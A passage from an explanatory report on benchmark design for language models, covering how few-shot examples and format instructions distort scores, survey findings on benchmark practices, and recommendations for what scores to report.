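The method can separate a distortion in one task from the abilities behind the others, but if every task used matched examples in the same way, the resulting gain could look like an ability. All 19 tasks in the thesis are also multiple-choice, and the program picks the most probable letter, so unreadable replies never arise. The method is therefore best used after comparing prompts, with scores from several kinds of test.

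### What benchmark makers do now

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark makers carry out checks like these. They narrowed 46,114 conference papers to 445 that introduced language-model benchmarks, which 29 specialists reviewed. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar abilities.

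Format problems could affect many benchmarks. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matches with a stored answer for at least part of their scoring, and 21.1% used structured formats such as JSON. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

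Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked questions, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the test's validity. None of these eight recommendations is specifically about few-shot examples, but the advice to measure only the intended ability applies directly to them. For this, the paper suggests testing separately whether a model can follow the format, letting it retry after a badly formatted reply, and checking that the program which extracts answers is accurate and unbiased. A retry is a simple alternative to examples because it gives the model another chance to state its answer in the right form without showing it sample answers.

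Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" when it requested comments on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The request closed in March 2026.

### Choosing what to report

Dropping the examples is the simplest solution, and for instruction-tuned models it usually lowers scores little, if at all. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models on questions about images, with no examples, random examples and examples similar to the question. The instruction-tuned models gained very little from examples or did worse with them. These models were small (at most 9 billion parameters), but the result agrees with the mathematics tests in Case 2. Base models may still need examples.

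Stating the format in words is better than just leaving the examples out. Desai and colleagues tested both approaches on a small Phi model that classified online comments as toxic or not. Without an instruction or examples, it gave almost no readable replies. Two or four examples helped, but one sentence telling it to reply only "True" or "False" worked better, making nearly every reply readable. With that sentence in the prompt, adding examples hardly changed the answers.

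Without the sentence, the examples also moved the model's answers towards an even split. Half of the examples were labelled "True", but only 10.8% of the comments in the test were toxic. Balanced examples don't reveal which answer is more common, but when the test is unbalanced they may wrongly suggest that the answers are evenly split.

A badly worded instruction can also distort a benchmark. In another benchmark that Desai and colleagues used, the prompt told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52. Checking the stored correct answers against the instruction before testing would catch this kind of mistake.

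Neutral examples, either trivial questions or stories of mixed types, are a sensible choice for base models and for formats that are hard to describe. They shouldn't vary with the category of the test question. Mixed stories are more realistic than trivial questions but can still demonstrate a reasoning step, so trivial questions are safer for a theory-of-mind test.

The main score for an instruction-tuned model should come from a prompt with a clear format instruction and no examples, and the valid-answer rate should appear beside it. A designer who has a reason to use matched examples should report that score in a separate column, together with the score from always giving the examples' most common answer. The full set of seven prompts is worth running once, on a handful of models, when the benchmark is new. Later users can run two or three of the prompts. Publishing every reply, the exact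 prompts and the scoring program would let others repeat the subtraction.

Testers have good reason to keep matched examples when they want to find the best a model can do. A safety tester who wants to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous task should worry more about underestimating it than about giving it too much help. If a company plans to put examples of the same kind in its product's prompts, the matched score describes the product better than any other. *CME-SpectrumBench* adds that examples make the result depend less on the tester's skill at writing prompts.

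None of this justifies an answer leak. The invented model's 78.4% overstates what it can do with help, because part of that score comes from knowing each type's usual answer. The 71% from the balanced match is the better estimate of its best performance.

Trying many prompts and reporting the highest score adds another bias, because that score is partly due to luck. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a study of detecting misbehaviour by AI systems, measures this bias by choosing the best prompting strategy on one half of the data and scoring it on the other, over 20 splits. With 400 stories, this means using 200 to choose the examples and the other 200 to calculate the reported score, with all four types of story in each half.
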